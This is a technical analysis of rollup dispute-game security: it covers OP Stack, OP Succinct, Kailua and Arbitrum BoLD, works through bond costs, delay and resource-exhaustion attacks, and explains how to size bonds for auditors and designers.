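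A much cheaper attack delays withdrawals by 3.5 days. According to the contract source on Etherscan, each claim stays open to further answers until the clock for answering it runs out, even if someone has already answered it. An attacker can therefore challenge a correct proposal just before its 3.5 days are up and extend the game to seven days, however quickly the defender replies. Withdrawals must wait another 3.5 days after the game ends, so they take up to 10.5 days instead of seven.

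That challenge costs the attacker a bond of less than 0.09 ETH. It delays only one proposal, and L2BEAT notes that users can withdraw using a later one. To delay everyone, the attacker has to challenge every proposal. Proposals came roughly once an hour in 2024, and at that rate the attacker would lose about 2.1 ETH a day in bonds. In BoLD, a late challenge without censorship adds only a few hours of delay.

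### What each move costs

For a move at depth d, the bond is

200 gwei × 400,000 × 1.09493^d = 0.08 × 1.09493^d ETH.

A gwei is a billionth of an ETH, and 200 gwei is the assumed price of a unit of gas. According to Base's bond specification, the 400,000 gas at the top is about twice the cost of an answer there, and the 300 million gas at the bottom is about twice the cost of the largest possible data upload. Applied at each of 73 depths, the multiplier produces this 750-fold increase. The assumed price is fixed, so if gas stayed above 200 gwei for long, the administrators would have to switch to a version with higher bonds.

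| Depth | Bond for one move (ETH) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.20 |
| 30 | 1.22 |
| 50 | 7.45 |
| 70 | 45.7 |
| 72 | 54.8 |
| 73 | 60 |

The bonds along one path from top to bottom total about 691 ETH, including 210 ETH for the last four moves. Optimism's *OP-Challenger explainer*, a guide to the program that plays for the honest side, gives the total as 631.2 ETH, which matches the sum down to depth 72, without the final 60 ETH.

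The two sides pay nearly the same amount because each bond is only 9.5% larger than the one before it. If depth 0 is paired with depth 1, depth 2 with depth 3, and so on down to 72 and 73, the side moving at odd depths pays 1.09493 times as much as the other, for totals of 361 ETH and 330 ETH. The challengers of a proposal always move at odd depths, so the defender pays the larger share when the proposal is false.

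An attacker who opens many branches forces the defender to post a bond on each one. Suppose a dispute over a false proposal has reached an honest claim at depth 71. The attacker posts 100 different false answers at depth 72, with bonds totaling 5,480 ETH. If even one of them stands, the honest claim fails, so the defender has to answer all 100 at depth 73, with bonds totaling 6,000 ETH. The same ratio applies higher up the tree, where bonds are smaller. The defender avoids a bond only when answering a claim at depth 73, because it answers with a one-step proof.

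The defender gets its own bonds back and collects the attacker's, but with the current default settings, the money arrives at least seven days after the game ends, too late to pay for other disputes in the same week. Optimism tells chain operators that honest challengers together need more ETH than the attacker has. L2BEAT also lists resource exhaustion as a risk of this game.

Extra branches don't lengthen the game, since they all run at once, but somebody has to resolve every claim in them. Resolving a claim with thousands of answers in a single loop could take more gas than an Ethereum block allows, leaving the game stuck. The contract avoids this by letting callers process the answers in batches. An auditor should look for the same protection in any game that allows unlimited answers to one claim.

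### The leftmost answer takes the bond

Several answers to a false claim may go unrefuted, but the contract pays the bond only to the leftmost, the one about the earliest state. Suppose the attacker posts a false S8 and the defender attacks it with the true S4. An accomplice then posts a defence, an S12 computed correctly from the false S8. Nobody can refute this S12, because every step between the two states is valid. The defender still gets the bond, because S4 comes before S12.

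The rule lets an attacker save its bond in a different way. Base's specification gives an example with two players, Alice and Bob. Applied to the sixteen steps, it runs as follows:

1. Alice proposes the true S16.
2. Bob attacks it with the true S8.
3. Alice accepts S8 and answers with the true S12.
4. Bob attacks his own S8 with a claim about S4.

Alice's S12 defeats Bob's S8, so her proposal is safe. But Bob's S4 is further left, and if nobody answers it, Bob gets his own bond back. Base calls this a freeloader claim. It cannot change the result, but it takes away the payment meant to make honest play worthwhile.

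To stop Bob, Alice has to answer S4. Her answer goes at depth 3, where the proposal's opponents normally move, so it uses the clock that Bob has been running down. Without the three-hour extension, Bob could post S8 just before the deadline and leave her only seconds to reply.

Code4rena's *Optimism Superchain Findings & Analysis Report* (2024), the result of an audit competition, describes a trap that uses freeloader claims. The attacker arranges for the last step of the freeloader branch to require a large data upload. The defender answers the freeloader claim and posts bonds all the way down, but cannot finish the 24-hour upload in three hours. The attacker then collects the defender's bonds in that branch, including about 54 ETH for the deepest one alone. Optimism responded by adding the 27-hour extension.

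According to Base's specification for honest players, the defender's program answers every claim against its own claims. It also answers rival answers that are level with its own or further left, but ignores those further right. An attacker can stall by playing both sides of an ignored branch down to depth 73, which keeps the game open for the full 17 days. The attacker has to lock up about 691 ETH in bonds, but nearly all of it passes between its own accounts. L2BEAT likewise warns that Sybils can play each other at no cost, because winners receive the losers' whole stake.

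### Who can overrule the game

OP Mainnet also relies on a guardian, who can pause withdrawals, blacklist an individual game, or change which type of game counts for withdrawals. Withdrawals based on a game can't begin until 3.5 days after it ends, which gives the guardian time to act. According to L2BEAT, the Optimism Security Council holds this role and needs ten of its 13 members to agree. The Optimism Foundation can also pause withdrawals through this role, and each pause expires after three months unless the council extends it.

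A separate contract holds the bonds and delays payment after a player requests it. The delay is 3.5 days by default on new chains, while Optimism's *Fault proofs security* gives seven days for OP Mainnet. During the delay, the contract's owner can take the money if the game has assigned it to the wrong party.

When a game is blacklisted, the current contracts return every bond to the account that posted it, including the attacker's. Optimism argues that outspending honest challengers is pointless because the guardian can step in and give them the attacker's bonds, but blacklisting alone does not do this. To punish the attacker, the owner of the bond contract has to seize the money separately before it leaves the contract, which on OP Mainnet requires the Foundation and the Security Council to act together. If they blacklist the game without seizing the bonds, an attacker whose exhaustion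 attack fails loses little more than gas fees and the use of its money for a few weeks.

According to L2BEAT, users could still withdraw if the Security Council disappeared and the rollup's operators turned malicious. But without the council, nobody could blacklist a game that the defender lost because it lacked funds. Security against a rich attacker therefore depends on an honest guardian or on honest challengers with more money than the attacker.

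The Foundation and the Security Council, acting together, can also override a correct result by upgrading the contracts immediately, which leaves users no time to withdraw first.

### Flaws and returns to permissioned operation

Optimism opened the game to everyone in June 2024 and closed it in August, after three audits had found flaws. The Foundation switched to a fallback in which only one trusted party could propose states. Writing for the developer OP Labs, Mofi said in *Upgrade Proposal #10* that nobody had exploited the flaws and that user funds had never been at risk.

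In one of them, an attacker could defeat a correct claim about block 13 by answering with a correct history that ran to block 14. The contract did not pass the claim's final block number to the simulated computer, so the extra block counted as evidence against the claim. Another let a player change the recorded length of uploaded data after the upload's challenge period had ended. Code4rena showed that this could make the simulation produce a false state.

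The fallback also caused delays because it invalidated all pending withdrawals. Someone who had already waited six days faced a total wait of 13. Mofi proposed using the fallback before any attack only for flaws that are cheap to exploit. If an exploit required playing to full depth, the team would publish the flaw at once and blacklist any game that used it. One commenter objected that a system that is often in fallback depends mostly on the honesty of its council.

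An upgrade in November 2025 fixed two more flaws, which the team disclosed afterward. Optimism's *Disclosing two fault proof system vulnerabilities* explains that a rollup transaction could call ecrecover, a built-in function for checking signatures, with an enormous input. The function ignores the excess, but the full input would not fit in an Ethereum transaction, so nobody could supply the result that the simulation needed. Exploiting this flaw would have required about 300 ETH in bonds. The other flaw came from a new Ethereum limit on gas per transaction and affected only test networks. Auditors should check that the final step for every possible rollup operation fits in one base-layer transaction, and check again whenever the base layer changes its limits.

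### What the chains run now

OP Mainnet still uses the bond-per-move game. On September 24, 2026, it moved from game type 8 to type 9, whose claims identify a state by its timestamp instead of its block number. The clocks, depths and bonds stayed the same, and anyone can still propose and challenge. In the new fallback, type 5, only one party can propose states and there are no challengers, so the guardian has to catch any false proposal.

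New OP Stack chains start by default with a permissioned game between one designated proposer and one designated challenger. Existing chains sometimes return to a permissioned game. L2BEAT records that on September 16, 2026, the guardian of BOB, an OP Stack chain with a different dispute game, moved withdrawals back to the permissioned version.

Base left the bond-per-move game on May 28, 2026, according to Bankless' *Base Deploys Its Azul Upgrade on Mainnet* (2026). The replacement combines secure hardware with validity proofs. Base's *Proof System* gives two reasons for the switch: withdrawals took at least seven days, and a false state could become final if challengers could not pay for every dispute. Base adds that centralised safeguards reduce the second risk but are not a long-term solution.

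## Ending a dispute with a validity proof

The OP Stack's bond-per-move game can take 73 moves to isolate one disputed instruction. A designer can skip that search by having one side submit a validity proof once a claim is contested. The contract can check the proof without rerunning the computation.

Dave still bisects and uses a validity proof only for the last step of a match. OP Succinct's optimistic mode and RISC Zero's Kailua don't use bisection. Without bisection, an attacker has few moves to censor or stall, so it will try to make the defender produce more proofs than the defender can afford or finish in time.

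### OP Succinct: a challenged claim fails unless someone proves it

Li, in *Introducing OP Succinct Lite*, describes the game in four steps:

1. A proposer posts a claim about the rollup's state, with a bond.
2. A challenger has a fixed time, for example 12 hours, to contest the claim by posting another bond.
3. The proposer or anyone else then has a second fixed time, for example 24 hours, to submit a validity proof of the claim.
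4. The contract checks the proof and gives the bonds to the winner.

In Li's account, a challenger has to post a bond but never has to prove anything, though Succinct's *Fault Proof Challenger* mentions "counter-proofs". When an honest challenger disputes a false claim, the attacker cannot prove the claim, so it fails at the deadline and the challenger doesn't have to pay for a proof. But a baseless challenge to a true claim always forces someone to pay for one.

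Each chain chooses its own settings. The deployment guide from Succinct, the company behind the system, gives example periods of seven days for challenges and one day for proofs. For the rollup Celo, L2BEAT lists 3.5 days for challenges, one day for proofs and a challenger bond of 0.01 ETH. Only approved parties may challenge on Celo. Li expects the required bonds to total 5 to 15 ETH, depending on the configuration.

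### The OP Stack's own version

The OP Stack now has similar rules of its own, as game type 10. A chain can use them once the owner of its dispute contracts registers that type. Optimism's *ZK Dispute Game Mechanics* lets anyone propose, challenge or prove, and sets the payments as follows:

| Outcome | Proposer's bond | Challenger's bond |
|---|---|---|
| No challenge | Back to proposer | – |
| Challenge, no proof in time | To challenger | Back to challenger |
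| Challenge, proposer proves the claim | Back to proposer | To proposer |
| Challenge, someone else proves the claim | Back to proposer | To that prover |

The losing challenger therefore pays for the proof, but the money arrives as late as in the bond-per-move game.

A claim can build on an earlier one that the contract has not yet confirmed. If the earlier claim fails, every claim built on it fails too, including those with valid proofs. Suppose an attacker challenges 100 correct claims in a row, each built on the one before. If the defender proves the last 99 but misses the deadline for the first, the attacker wins the proposers' bonds on all 100.

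### Kailua: one bond per proposer and no deadline for proofs

According to the *Design Overview* from Boundless, RISC Zero's proving network, the only way to challenge a claim in Kailua is to post a rival claim before the first one's challenge period ends. The contract then confirms neither claim until someone proves which is wrong at the first point where they differ, and there is no deadline for that proof.

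A claim can also include intermediate states, so that a proof of an error covers only a short part of the computation. L2BEAT's *MegaETH* describes a rollup whose claims each contain 3,600 such states, one per block. Anyone can eliminate a false claim by proving one block, or prove a whole claim correct and eliminate all its rivals at once.

A proposer posts one bond for all its claims. A single proof of an error removes the proposer, discards its later claims and gives the bond to the prover. Under the bond-per-move game, an honest proposer who posts hourly locks up 84 bonds of 0.08 ETH over 3.5 days, or 6.72 ETH in total. Boundless' *Kailua* suggests a single bond of 0.08 ETH instead.

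The same guide says Sybils must prove each other's errors "at no added cost to the honest defender". But an attacker who wants delay can post false claims and then do nothing. In Boundless' worked example, a correct claim with two false rivals needs two proofs before the contract can confirm it, and the honest side may have to supply both. Because there is no deadline, the honest side can't lose by default, but if it runs out of money, the chain waits until somebody pays for the remaining proofs.

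### How long an attacker can delay the result

In OP Succinct's game, a baseless challenge made just before the deadline delays the result by at most the proving period, which is usually a day. If the proof takes four hours, the delay is about four hours. In Optimism's version, an early challenge can shorten the game, because a valid proof ends it immediately. The contract accepts only one challenge per claim, so an attacker cannot restart the proving period.

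The attacker can also censor challenges or proofs. With the deployment guide's settings, it must keep out every challenge for seven days to get a false claim confirmed, but it can defeat a true claim by keeping out the proof for only one day. Censoring the proof wins the attacker the proposer's bond and delays withdrawals, but it does not confirm a false state, and an honest party can propose the true one again.

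Kailua's delay depends on how many proofs the defender can produce at once. Boundless estimates that its proving service can prove the hardest single block in under an hour. Suppose 100 false rivals arrive at the end of the challenge period and each requires an hour of proving. One prover, the default in Boundless' *Kailua Validator*, would need about four days, and ten provers would need ten hours. With one prover, 720 false rivals would cause a month's delay and cost the attacker 57.6 ETH in bonds, at 0.08 ETH each.

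Rival claims must also reach Ethereum in time. The introduction to Boundless' guide says Kailua extends the challenge period when the base layer is congested, but the guide's setup instructions say this is not yet implemented. An auditor should check the contracts.

### What one attack costs, and what a hundred cost

Published proving costs vary widely. Boundless' *Introducing OP Kailua* lists $14 to $22 for ordinary OP Mainnet blocks in its early benchmarks, and about $100 for the worst case. BOB, a rollup that later used Kailua, reported about $3 per proof. Li puts the cost of proving every transaction with OP Succinct at less than half a cent each.

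An OP Succinct proof has to cover the whole claim. By Li's figure, proving a claim with 100,000 transactions would cost up to $500. Succinct recommends a challenger bond of at least ten times the proving cost, or $5,000 in this case. The table compares this with Kailua at $100 per proof and a bond of 0.08 ETH, which Boundless values at about $300. The table leaves out gas and uses an assumed bond of $5,000 for OP Succinct's proposers as well.

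| Attack | Attacker's bonds | Proofs needed | Proving cost | Bonds the defender adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OP Succinct, 1 baseless challenge | $5,000 | 1 | $500 | None |
| OP Succinct, 100 baseless challenges | $500,000 | 100 | $50,000 | None |
| OP Succinct, 1 false claim | $5,000 | 0 | $0 | $5,000 |
| OP Succinct, 100 separate false claims | $500,000 | 0 | $0 | $500,000 |
| Kailua, 1 false claim | $300 | 1 | $100 | $300 |
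| Kailua, 100 false claims from one account | $300 | 1 | $100 | $300 |
| Kailua, 100 false claims from 100 accounts | $30,000 | 100 | $10,000 | $300 |

A high challenger bond makes baseless challenges expensive, but it also makes it more expensive for honest challengers to contest false claims. If proposers posted only $500, an attacker could put up $50,000 in bonds and force honest challengers to lock up $500,000. If even one false claim went unchallenged, the attacker could steal from the rollup. The attacker would start each false claim from the same true state, because if the claims built on one another, challenging the first would be enough.

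Whether one proof can defeat many claims depends on the design. In OP Succinct's game, each challenged claim needs its own proof. In Kailua, proving the correct claim in full defeats all its rivals, but with MegaETH's settings that means proving 3,600 blocks. At $14 to $22 a block, the full proof would cost $50,400 to $79,200, while proving 100 rivals wrong one at a time would cost $1,400 to $2,200. The full proof becomes cheaper only at about 3,600 rivals, or somewhat fewer if proving blocks together lowers the price.

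Gas can use up much of Kailua's suggested $300 bond. Submitting a proof of an error takes up to 470,000 gas, or about 0.046 ETH at the gas price Shoup assumed for BoLD. After paying for that gas and a $100 proof, the prover has less than $30 of the bond left.

MegaETH's bond is only 0.00001 ETH, about four cents at the same exchange rate. But outsiders cannot flood the chain with false claims, because only one proposer, the Vanguard, may post claims. If the Vanguard posts a false claim, others can prove it wrong but cannot replace it, and the chain stops until the Vanguard posts a correct one.

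According to Base's *Proof Contracts*, each claim in Base's new proof system starts with a proof, and challengers must also obtain one, from secure hardware or cryptography. An attacker without a proof cannot force the defender to do any work, but an honest challenger has to produce one to remove a false claim.

### Taking the reward without doing the proof

Newer versions of Kailua let a prover lock collateral for a permit that reserves the reward for proving a claim wrong. If exactly one permit exists and is active when the proof arrives, its holder receives the proposer's bond, no matter who produced the proof. Gonzalez, Shishkin and Diamond (2026), in *Auditing Report*, found that an attacker could watch for a pending proof and acquire a permit just before it arrived. The developers fixed this by adding a delay before a permit becomes active.

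The delay does not stop an attacker who plans ahead:

1. The attacker posts a false claim from one account and immediately buys the first permit from another.
2. The permit becomes active while honest provers are still working.
3. An honest prover submits the proof, and the contract pays the false claim's bond to the attacker's second account.

The attacker also gets its collateral back, so the attack costs little more than gas, while the honest prover pays for a proof and receives nothing. The prover can avoid this by finishing before the permit becomes active or by waiting for it to expire, though waiting lengthens the dispute. Kailua's validator software can wait up to a day by default before it starts a proof. An auditor should therefore compare the permit delay with the full time a prover needs, including any waiting, not just the time a transaction spends in the queue.

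### When the defender cannot get a proof in time

Succinct's *Fault Proof Proposer* describes software that works on eight challenged claims at once by default and gives each proof up to four hours. If every proof takes the full four hours, it can finish 48 in a day. At that rate, an attacker who challenged 100 claims at once would make it miss the one-day deadline on 52 of them. To finish all 100 in time, each proof would have to take less than 1 hour and 50 minutes.

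With a new claim every hour and a seven-day challenge period, 168 claims are open at any time, so there can easily be 100 to challenge. Operators can raise the limit of eight, and outside provers can help in return for the challengers' bonds, but the operators and outside provers may all be competing for the same hardware.

The attacker can also make proofs more expensive by deliberately filling a block with transactions that are hard to prove. Boundless puts the hardest block at 100 billion processor cycles, about six to nine times as many as the ordinary blocks in its benchmarks. A bond set at ten times the cost of an ordinary proof may barely exceed the cost of proving such a block. Optimism's *ZK Dispute Game* warns that such content could even put a true claim beyond a prover's memory or computing limits. If someone challenges that claim, it fails along with everything built on it.

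In Kailua, a shortage of provers causes delay and higher costs rather than a lost claim. By default, the validator may bid up to 200 million wei (a wei is 10^-18 ETH) per cycle on the proving market. For the hardest block, the maximum bid is 20 ETH, or 250 times the suggested bond. Published estimates are far lower, but a defender needs to know how high its software will bid during an attack. A prover that takes such an order can also hold it for about 3.5 days before it times out.

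Succinct's challenger software has a test mode that challenges a chosen share of correct claims. Setting that share to 100% on a test network shows whether the defender can keep up. By default, the software checks at most 100 games for false claims, fewer than the 168 that may be open, so the test should include a false claim among more than 100 true ones.

### Errors in the proof system

An error in the proof system can let someone prove a false claim, or prevent anyone from proving a true one. Celo replaced its OP Succinct game contract in April 2026 because the proof code it relied on had both kinds of flaw. One let a malicious proposer start a proof from a false earlier state. The other let whoever published the rollup's transaction data craft that data so that honest proofs failed. Only parties with special permissions could exploit these flaws.

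If an error makes honest proofs fail, a true claim loses in OP Succinct's game when the proving deadline passes. In Kailua, the dispute would stay unresolved until the error was fixed, but the fix may still require someone with special powers. L2BEAT's *BOB* records that in December 2025, an error in the program Kailua was proving required an update to the proof system and a manual decision on one state.

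Turning off a faulty verifier, the contract that checks proofs, may not be enough either. According to a finding published by Immunefi, Base's contracts blocked new proofs after the verifier turned out to accept contradictory results, but still relied on proofs it had already accepted. An auditor should check that the contract tests whether a verifier is still trusted both when a proof arrives and when the contract confirms a claim.

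A broken proof check can also go unnoticed because most claims never face a challenge. *SI-RVP*, a design that bisects off-chain and then proves one instruction, had an indexing error that made its contract reject every valid proof. Its developers point out that tests of gas use alone would not have caught this. Before launch and after every upgrade, a test should submit a real proof of a true claim and confirm that the contract accepts it.

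## Setting the size of bonds

Bonds in a dispute game make an attacker pay for delaying everyone else, and make each false claim cost the attacker more than the defender must spend to answer it. A designer can calculate the bond needed for each purpose and use the larger one. This requires estimating the cost of the delay and the cost of the defence, then choosing the ratio of the attacker's spending to the defender's.

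### Pricing a delay

People whose withdrawals are stuck behind a dispute lose what their money could have earned elsewhere. Their loss is

value held up × yearly yield × delay in years.

Arbitrum applied this to its main chain in October 2024, when the bridge contract held about $3.4 billion. It assumed that everyone wanted to withdraw at once, could earn 5% a year elsewhere, and had to wait one extra week:

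$3.4 billion × 0.05 × 1/52 = $3.27 million.

The analysis recommended a bond of more than $3.7 million, and its final figure was 3,600 ETH. At its implied price of $2,560 per ETH, that bond is worth $9.2 million, or 2.8 times the harm to users. Buterin's griefing factor is therefore 0.36, meaning that an attacker who loses $1 costs users 36 cents.

To cause a full week's delay, the attacker also has to censor for most of a week. Without censorship, a late challenge in BoLD adds about five hours. Arbitrum One then adds a two-day grace period, which the Arbitrum Foundation proposed so that the Security Council could act if the one-step proof contracts had a serious bug. By the same formula, the total delay of about 53 hours would cost users about $1 million, a ninth of the bond.

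A bank run is also the worst-case assumption about how much money is waiting. Shoup compared it with ordinary traffic on Arbitrum One for a delay of 42 hours, which is how long one silent false claim could delay Dave with its proposed shorter rounds. The last column applies the same method to a one-week delay.

| Money held up | Cost of 42 hours | Cost of one week |
|---|---|---|
| The whole bridge, 1 million ETH | 240 ETH | 959 ETH |
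| One withdrawal of 100,000 ETH | 24 ETH | 96 ETH |
| Ordinary withdrawals, 270 ETH an hour | 1.4 ETH | 22 ETH |

In the last row, doubling the delay quadruples the cost, because a longer dispute makes each withdrawal wait longer and also delays more withdrawals.

Dave's suggested bond of 3 ETH covers only the ordinary case over 42 hours. Shoup found a couple of withdrawals of about 100,000 ETH within 90 days, and an attacker can wait for one. A commenter doubted that bonds should cover the worst case, since the attacker's direct profit from delay is small. Shoup conceded that the right level was "murky territory", but still favoured a bond much larger than 3 ETH because some costs of delay are hard to measure. The formula includes only lost interest, but someone who needs the money to repay a loan that week could lose far more. A bond that covers the single large withdrawal therefore seems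 a sensible minimum, and one that covers a bank run seems a cautious target.

### Pricing the defence

Alvarez and colleagues point out that a bond must at least cover the gas the defender spends on answering one false claim. Otherwise the forfeited money cannot repay the defender even after a win.

The Arbitrum Foundation estimated that one full challenge in the three-level version on Arbitrum One would use 62.6 million gas, nearly five times Shoup's figure for a single level. That much gas costs 3.1 ETH at 50 gwei per unit and 31.3 ETH at 500 gwei. The attacker chooses when to attack, so the designer should plan for the higher price.

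Computing adds very little to the defender's costs. Arbitrum found that the most compute-intensive part of a sub-dispute took two and a half hours on a rented server and cost about $2.50. Computing for a hundred simultaneous sub-disputes would cost only about $250, but the defender would need a hundred such servers ready at once.

The defender posts 555 ETH at the bigstep level and 79 ETH at the smallstep level, and gets both back after winning. At 4% a year, locking up this 634 ETH for two weeks costs about 1 ETH in interest, which is the figure to use for repaying the defender. But whether an attacker can exhaust the defender's funds depends on the full 634 ETH, because the defender must have all of it available during the dispute.

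### From a resource ratio to a set of bonds

Alvarez and colleagues define the resource ratio as the attacker's gas and bonds divided by the extra gas and bonds that the attack forces on the defender. They leave out the defender's bond on the true top-level claim, because somebody has to post that claim anyway.

In a single-level game, the defender's only extra cost is gas, so a ratio of ρ requires a bond of about ρ times the gas cost of answering one false claim.

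Adding levels changes this because the defender has to post bonds at the lower ones. If N false claims first go wrong in N different coarse intervals, the defender must post N bonds at the next level down, one for each finer commitment. The attacker can stop there without posting any bonds at that level. To keep the ratio at ρ, each upper bond must therefore be ρ times the lower bond plus gas.

Let g1, g2 and g3 be the defender's gas cost per false claim at the smallstep, bigstep and block levels. Ignoring the attacker's own gas, the bonds from the bottom up are

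S1 = ρ × g1

S2 = ρ × (S1 + g2)

S3 = ρ × (S2 + g3).

Substituting the first two lines into the third gives S3 = ρ³g1 + ρ²g2 + ρg3. Each extra level multiplies the top bond by roughly ρ. If ρ is 1, each level adds only its gas cost to the bond.

The table applies this rule to the Foundation's 31.3 ETH of gas at 500 gwei, split evenly between the levels for simplicity.

| Target ratio | Smallstep bond (ETH) | Bigstep bond (ETH) | Top-level bond (ETH) |
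|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 21 | 31 |
| 2 | 21 | 63 | 146 |
| 6.46 | 67 | 503 | 3,317 |
| 10 | 104 | 1,148 | 11,587 |
| 1,000 | 10,439 | 10.4 million | 10.4 billion |
| Arbitrum's published bonds | 79 | 555 | 3,600 |

Arbitrum gives its ratio as 6.46 at 500 gwei. With that ratio, the simplified rule comes within 15% of all three published bonds. Adding up the bonds and gas for a whole dispute gives a similar ratio. An attacker who contests one false claim at every level posts 4,234 ETH, and the defender adds 634 ETH. If each side also pays 31.3 ETH for gas, the ratio is 4,265 / 665, or 6.41. At 50 gwei it would be 6.65, so even a tenfold drop in the gas price hardly affects it.

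Arbitrum's published figure for a ratio of 1,000 does not fit the rule as well. It is a bond of 1 million ETH, then worth $2.56 billion, which Arbitrum rejects as unreasonable. With three levels, the rule gives about 10 billion ETH, far more than exists. A bond of 1 million ETH would be right for two levels and a gas cost of 1 ETH, but with three levels and gas at 500 gwei, it gives a ratio of only about 45.

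A single-level game could reach a ratio of 1,000 with a much smaller bond. Shoup's estimate of 13.3 million gas per false claim comes to 6.65 ETH at 500 gwei, so a bond of 6,650 ETH would be enough, less than twice Arbitrum's current bond. This figure leaves out the validity proofs that the defender would also have to pay for. Even so, a designer who wants a high ratio should try to remove a level before raising the bonds.

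Steeply rising bonds also make the lowest level comparatively cheap to flood. An attacker with a false claim already in place can post 45 smallstep bonds for the price of one top-level bond. A ratio of 1 reduces the problem because it keeps the lower bonds closer in size to the top one.

### What the ratio leaves out

Leaving out the defender's first bond makes small attacks look harder than they are. Against one false claim, the defender needs a first bond of 3,600 ETH for the true claim and another 665 ETH for the dispute. The attacker needs the same amount, so the ratio of the attacker's bonds to the defender's is 1. It rises to 4.2 against ten false claims and 6.1 against a hundred.

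Shoup's version of the ratio does include the first bond, which makes it possible to find the best bond for a single-level game. If the attacker has a budget T, each bond is B, and answering one false claim costs P, the defender needs at most

(T / B) × P + B.

A small bond B lets the attacker post many claims, while a large one makes the defender's own bond expensive. The defender's total is lowest when B = √(TP), and it then only doubles when the attacker's budget T quadruples. For T = 3 million ETH and P = 1.3 ETH, the best bond is about 2,000 ETH and the defender needs about 4,000 ETH in total, so the attacker's budget is about 750 times the defender's.

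### The values now in force

Arbitrum's bonds changed while its proposal was under discussion. The first version required 1,500 ETH to post a claim and another 3,600 ETH to open a top-level challenge. The Foundation merged these into one bond of 3,600 ETH, and later replaced lower-level bonds of 1,000, 100 and 10 ETH with the present bonds of 555 and 79 ETH.

Arbitrum's FAQ still lists the older total of 1,110 ETH for challenge bonds and a ratio of ten. Anyone planning a defence from that page would set aside too little. Defending against a $1 billion attack takes $155 million at a ratio of 6.46, rather than $100 million at a ratio of ten, plus the bond on the true claim.

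Data that L2BEAT stored in December 2025 lists an initial bond of 3,600 ETH for a chain with the same 6.4-day challenge period and two-day delay as Arbitrum One. Arbitrum's token holders, organised as the Arbitrum DAO, can change the bonds by vote, so an auditor should read all three values from the contracts.

The currency of the bonds matters too. Several forum members wanted bonds in ARB, Arbitrum's own token. Arbitrum objects that an attacker who seemed likely to win could drive down the price of ARB, which would make further false claims cheaper and the attack more likely to succeed. ETH is also easier to raise on Ethereum at short notice.

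### Who can afford to defend

One forum member called a bond of 3,600 ETH unreasonably high, since it takes only 32 ETH to become a validator on Ethereum. Arbitrum replies that anyone can check the chain without a bond, that the chain needs only one honest proposer, and that smaller defenders can pool their money. But a checker without a bond can only warn others, and if the established proposer fails, somebody has to put up the 3,600 ETH.

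A bonding pool is a contract tied to one claim. Anyone can create one, and others can rerun the transactions before deciding whether to contribute. Once the pool holds enough for the bond, anyone can make it post the claim. If the claim wins, the contributors can withdraw their shares. They don't have to trust each other, because the contract can use the money only for that claim.

Arbitrum allows about 6.4 days to fill a pool after a false claim appears, but using that time is dangerous because the false claim's timer runs while it has no rival. If the pool takes three days to fill, the defence can survive only about 3.4 more days of censorship instead of 6.4. The money should therefore be ready before any attack. Arbitrum has written software to create pools and contribute to them automatically, but its documentation lists the feature as not yet available.

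The DAO's treasury funded the first honest proposer. The Foundation asked the DAO for 4,234 ETH, enough for the top-level bond and one bond at each lower level, plus 900 ETH for gas and fees to other proposers. Bench (2024) submitted the request, *Funds to bootstrap the first BoLD validator*, for an on-chain vote that August, and it has since taken effect. Arbitrum's documentation explains how to use a pool but gives no example of one that has funded a claim.

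This budget covers one dispute. An attacker who posts two false claims with different first errors, at a cost of 7,200 ETH plus gas, can force the defender to post two bigstep bonds. After posting the first, the Foundation would have 79 ETH left and would need another 476 ETH to post the second. The treasury held 12,758 ETH when the Foundation made its request, but on Arbitrum rather than Ethereum. Unless someone advanced the money, it would have to be withdrawn to Ethereum while the dispute was delaying withdrawals. A defence fund should be held on the base layer, and somebody should be authorised to spend it within hours.

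Keeping an honest proposer in place costs fairly little by comparison. The Foundation proposed paying outside proposers about 4% a year on their bond, or up to 144 ETH, to match what they could earn by staking on Ethereum. Some delegates supported this but thought three years of funding was too long. Recipients must pass the Foundation's identity checks, so an anonymous defender can join a dispute but can't collect this payment.

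Large bonds are hardest to justify on small chains. For Nova, which held $46 million, the delay formula gives a weekly cost of about $44,000, or 17 ETH. But answering a false claim takes as much gas on Nova as on Arbitrum One, so a ratio of 6.46 would still require a bond of about 3,600 ETH, a fifth of the value held on the chain. A small chain can accept a lower ratio, use a game with fewer levels, or keep a list of approved validators, as Nova did.

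### Ways to manage with smaller bonds

A contract can start with a small bond and raise it as rival claims appear. Alvarez and colleagues propose a bond of one unit for the first claim, two for the second, and so on. If N false claims arrive before the true one, the attacker pays N(N + 1)/2 units and the defender posts a bond of N + 1. With a hundred false claims, the attacker pays 5,050 units and the defender posts 101. The defender also pays gas in proportion to N, but the ratio of the attacker's costs to the defender's still grows with the size of the attack. The designer also doesn't have to guess the attacker's budget.

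Extra levels weaken this method too. The ratio grows in proportion to N with one level, to the square root of N with two, and to the fourth root of N with three. Alvarez and colleagues consider the method practical for one or two levels and prefer fixed bonds for three or more.

Shoup also suggests switching to a full validity proof once enough false claims arrive. He estimates that proving an hour of Arbitrum's transactions and checking the proof would cost at most 0.8 ETH, allowing for Arbitrum's heavier computations. Ten separate disputes at 0.08 ETH each would cost as much, so the defender would prove the whole claim once there were ten or more false claims. A bond of 0.16 ETH would cover the costs, and the defender would never need more than 1.8 ETH.

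Both methods protect the defender's budget but do little to deter delay. With rising bonds that start at Shoup's 1.3 ETH, an attacker could dispute a claim for 2.6 ETH. The designer still needs a minimum bond based on the cost of delay, and on a large chain that minimum may be hundreds of ETH. Cheap proofs can remove the need for a high resource ratio, but large bonds may still be necessary.

### When the attacker wins its own bond back

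An attacker who uses a second account to defeat their own false claim loses only a fraction 1 − α of the bond, where α is the share that the contract pays to the winning challenger.

An honest challenger may win first. *Hollow Victory* (Lee, 2025) describes how a dishonest proposer could still recover most of the money. In its model, each challenger plays a separate dispute with the proposer, and the first to win takes the reward.

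1. The proposer sets up an auction contract and deposits an amount equal to the reward.
2. Challengers who have opened disputes bid for a guarantee that they will win first.
3. The highest bidder wins the auction and pays the second-highest bid.
4. The proposer loses to that bidder before finishing any other dispute, and collects the payment. If another challenger wins first, the bidder gets the proposer's deposit.

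Competition pushes the bids close to the full reward. Lee assumes n bidders whose valuations are spread evenly over a range of width μ just below it. If the proposer's bond is D, its expected loss is

(1 − α) × D + 2μ / (n + 1).

With a bond of 100 ETH, nine bidders and a range of 2 ETH, a proposer loses 0.4 ETH if the contract pays out the full bond and 99.4 ETH if it pays out 1%. Raising the reward to attract more challengers therefore helps the attacker in two ways, by increasing the share paid out, α, and by adding bidders.

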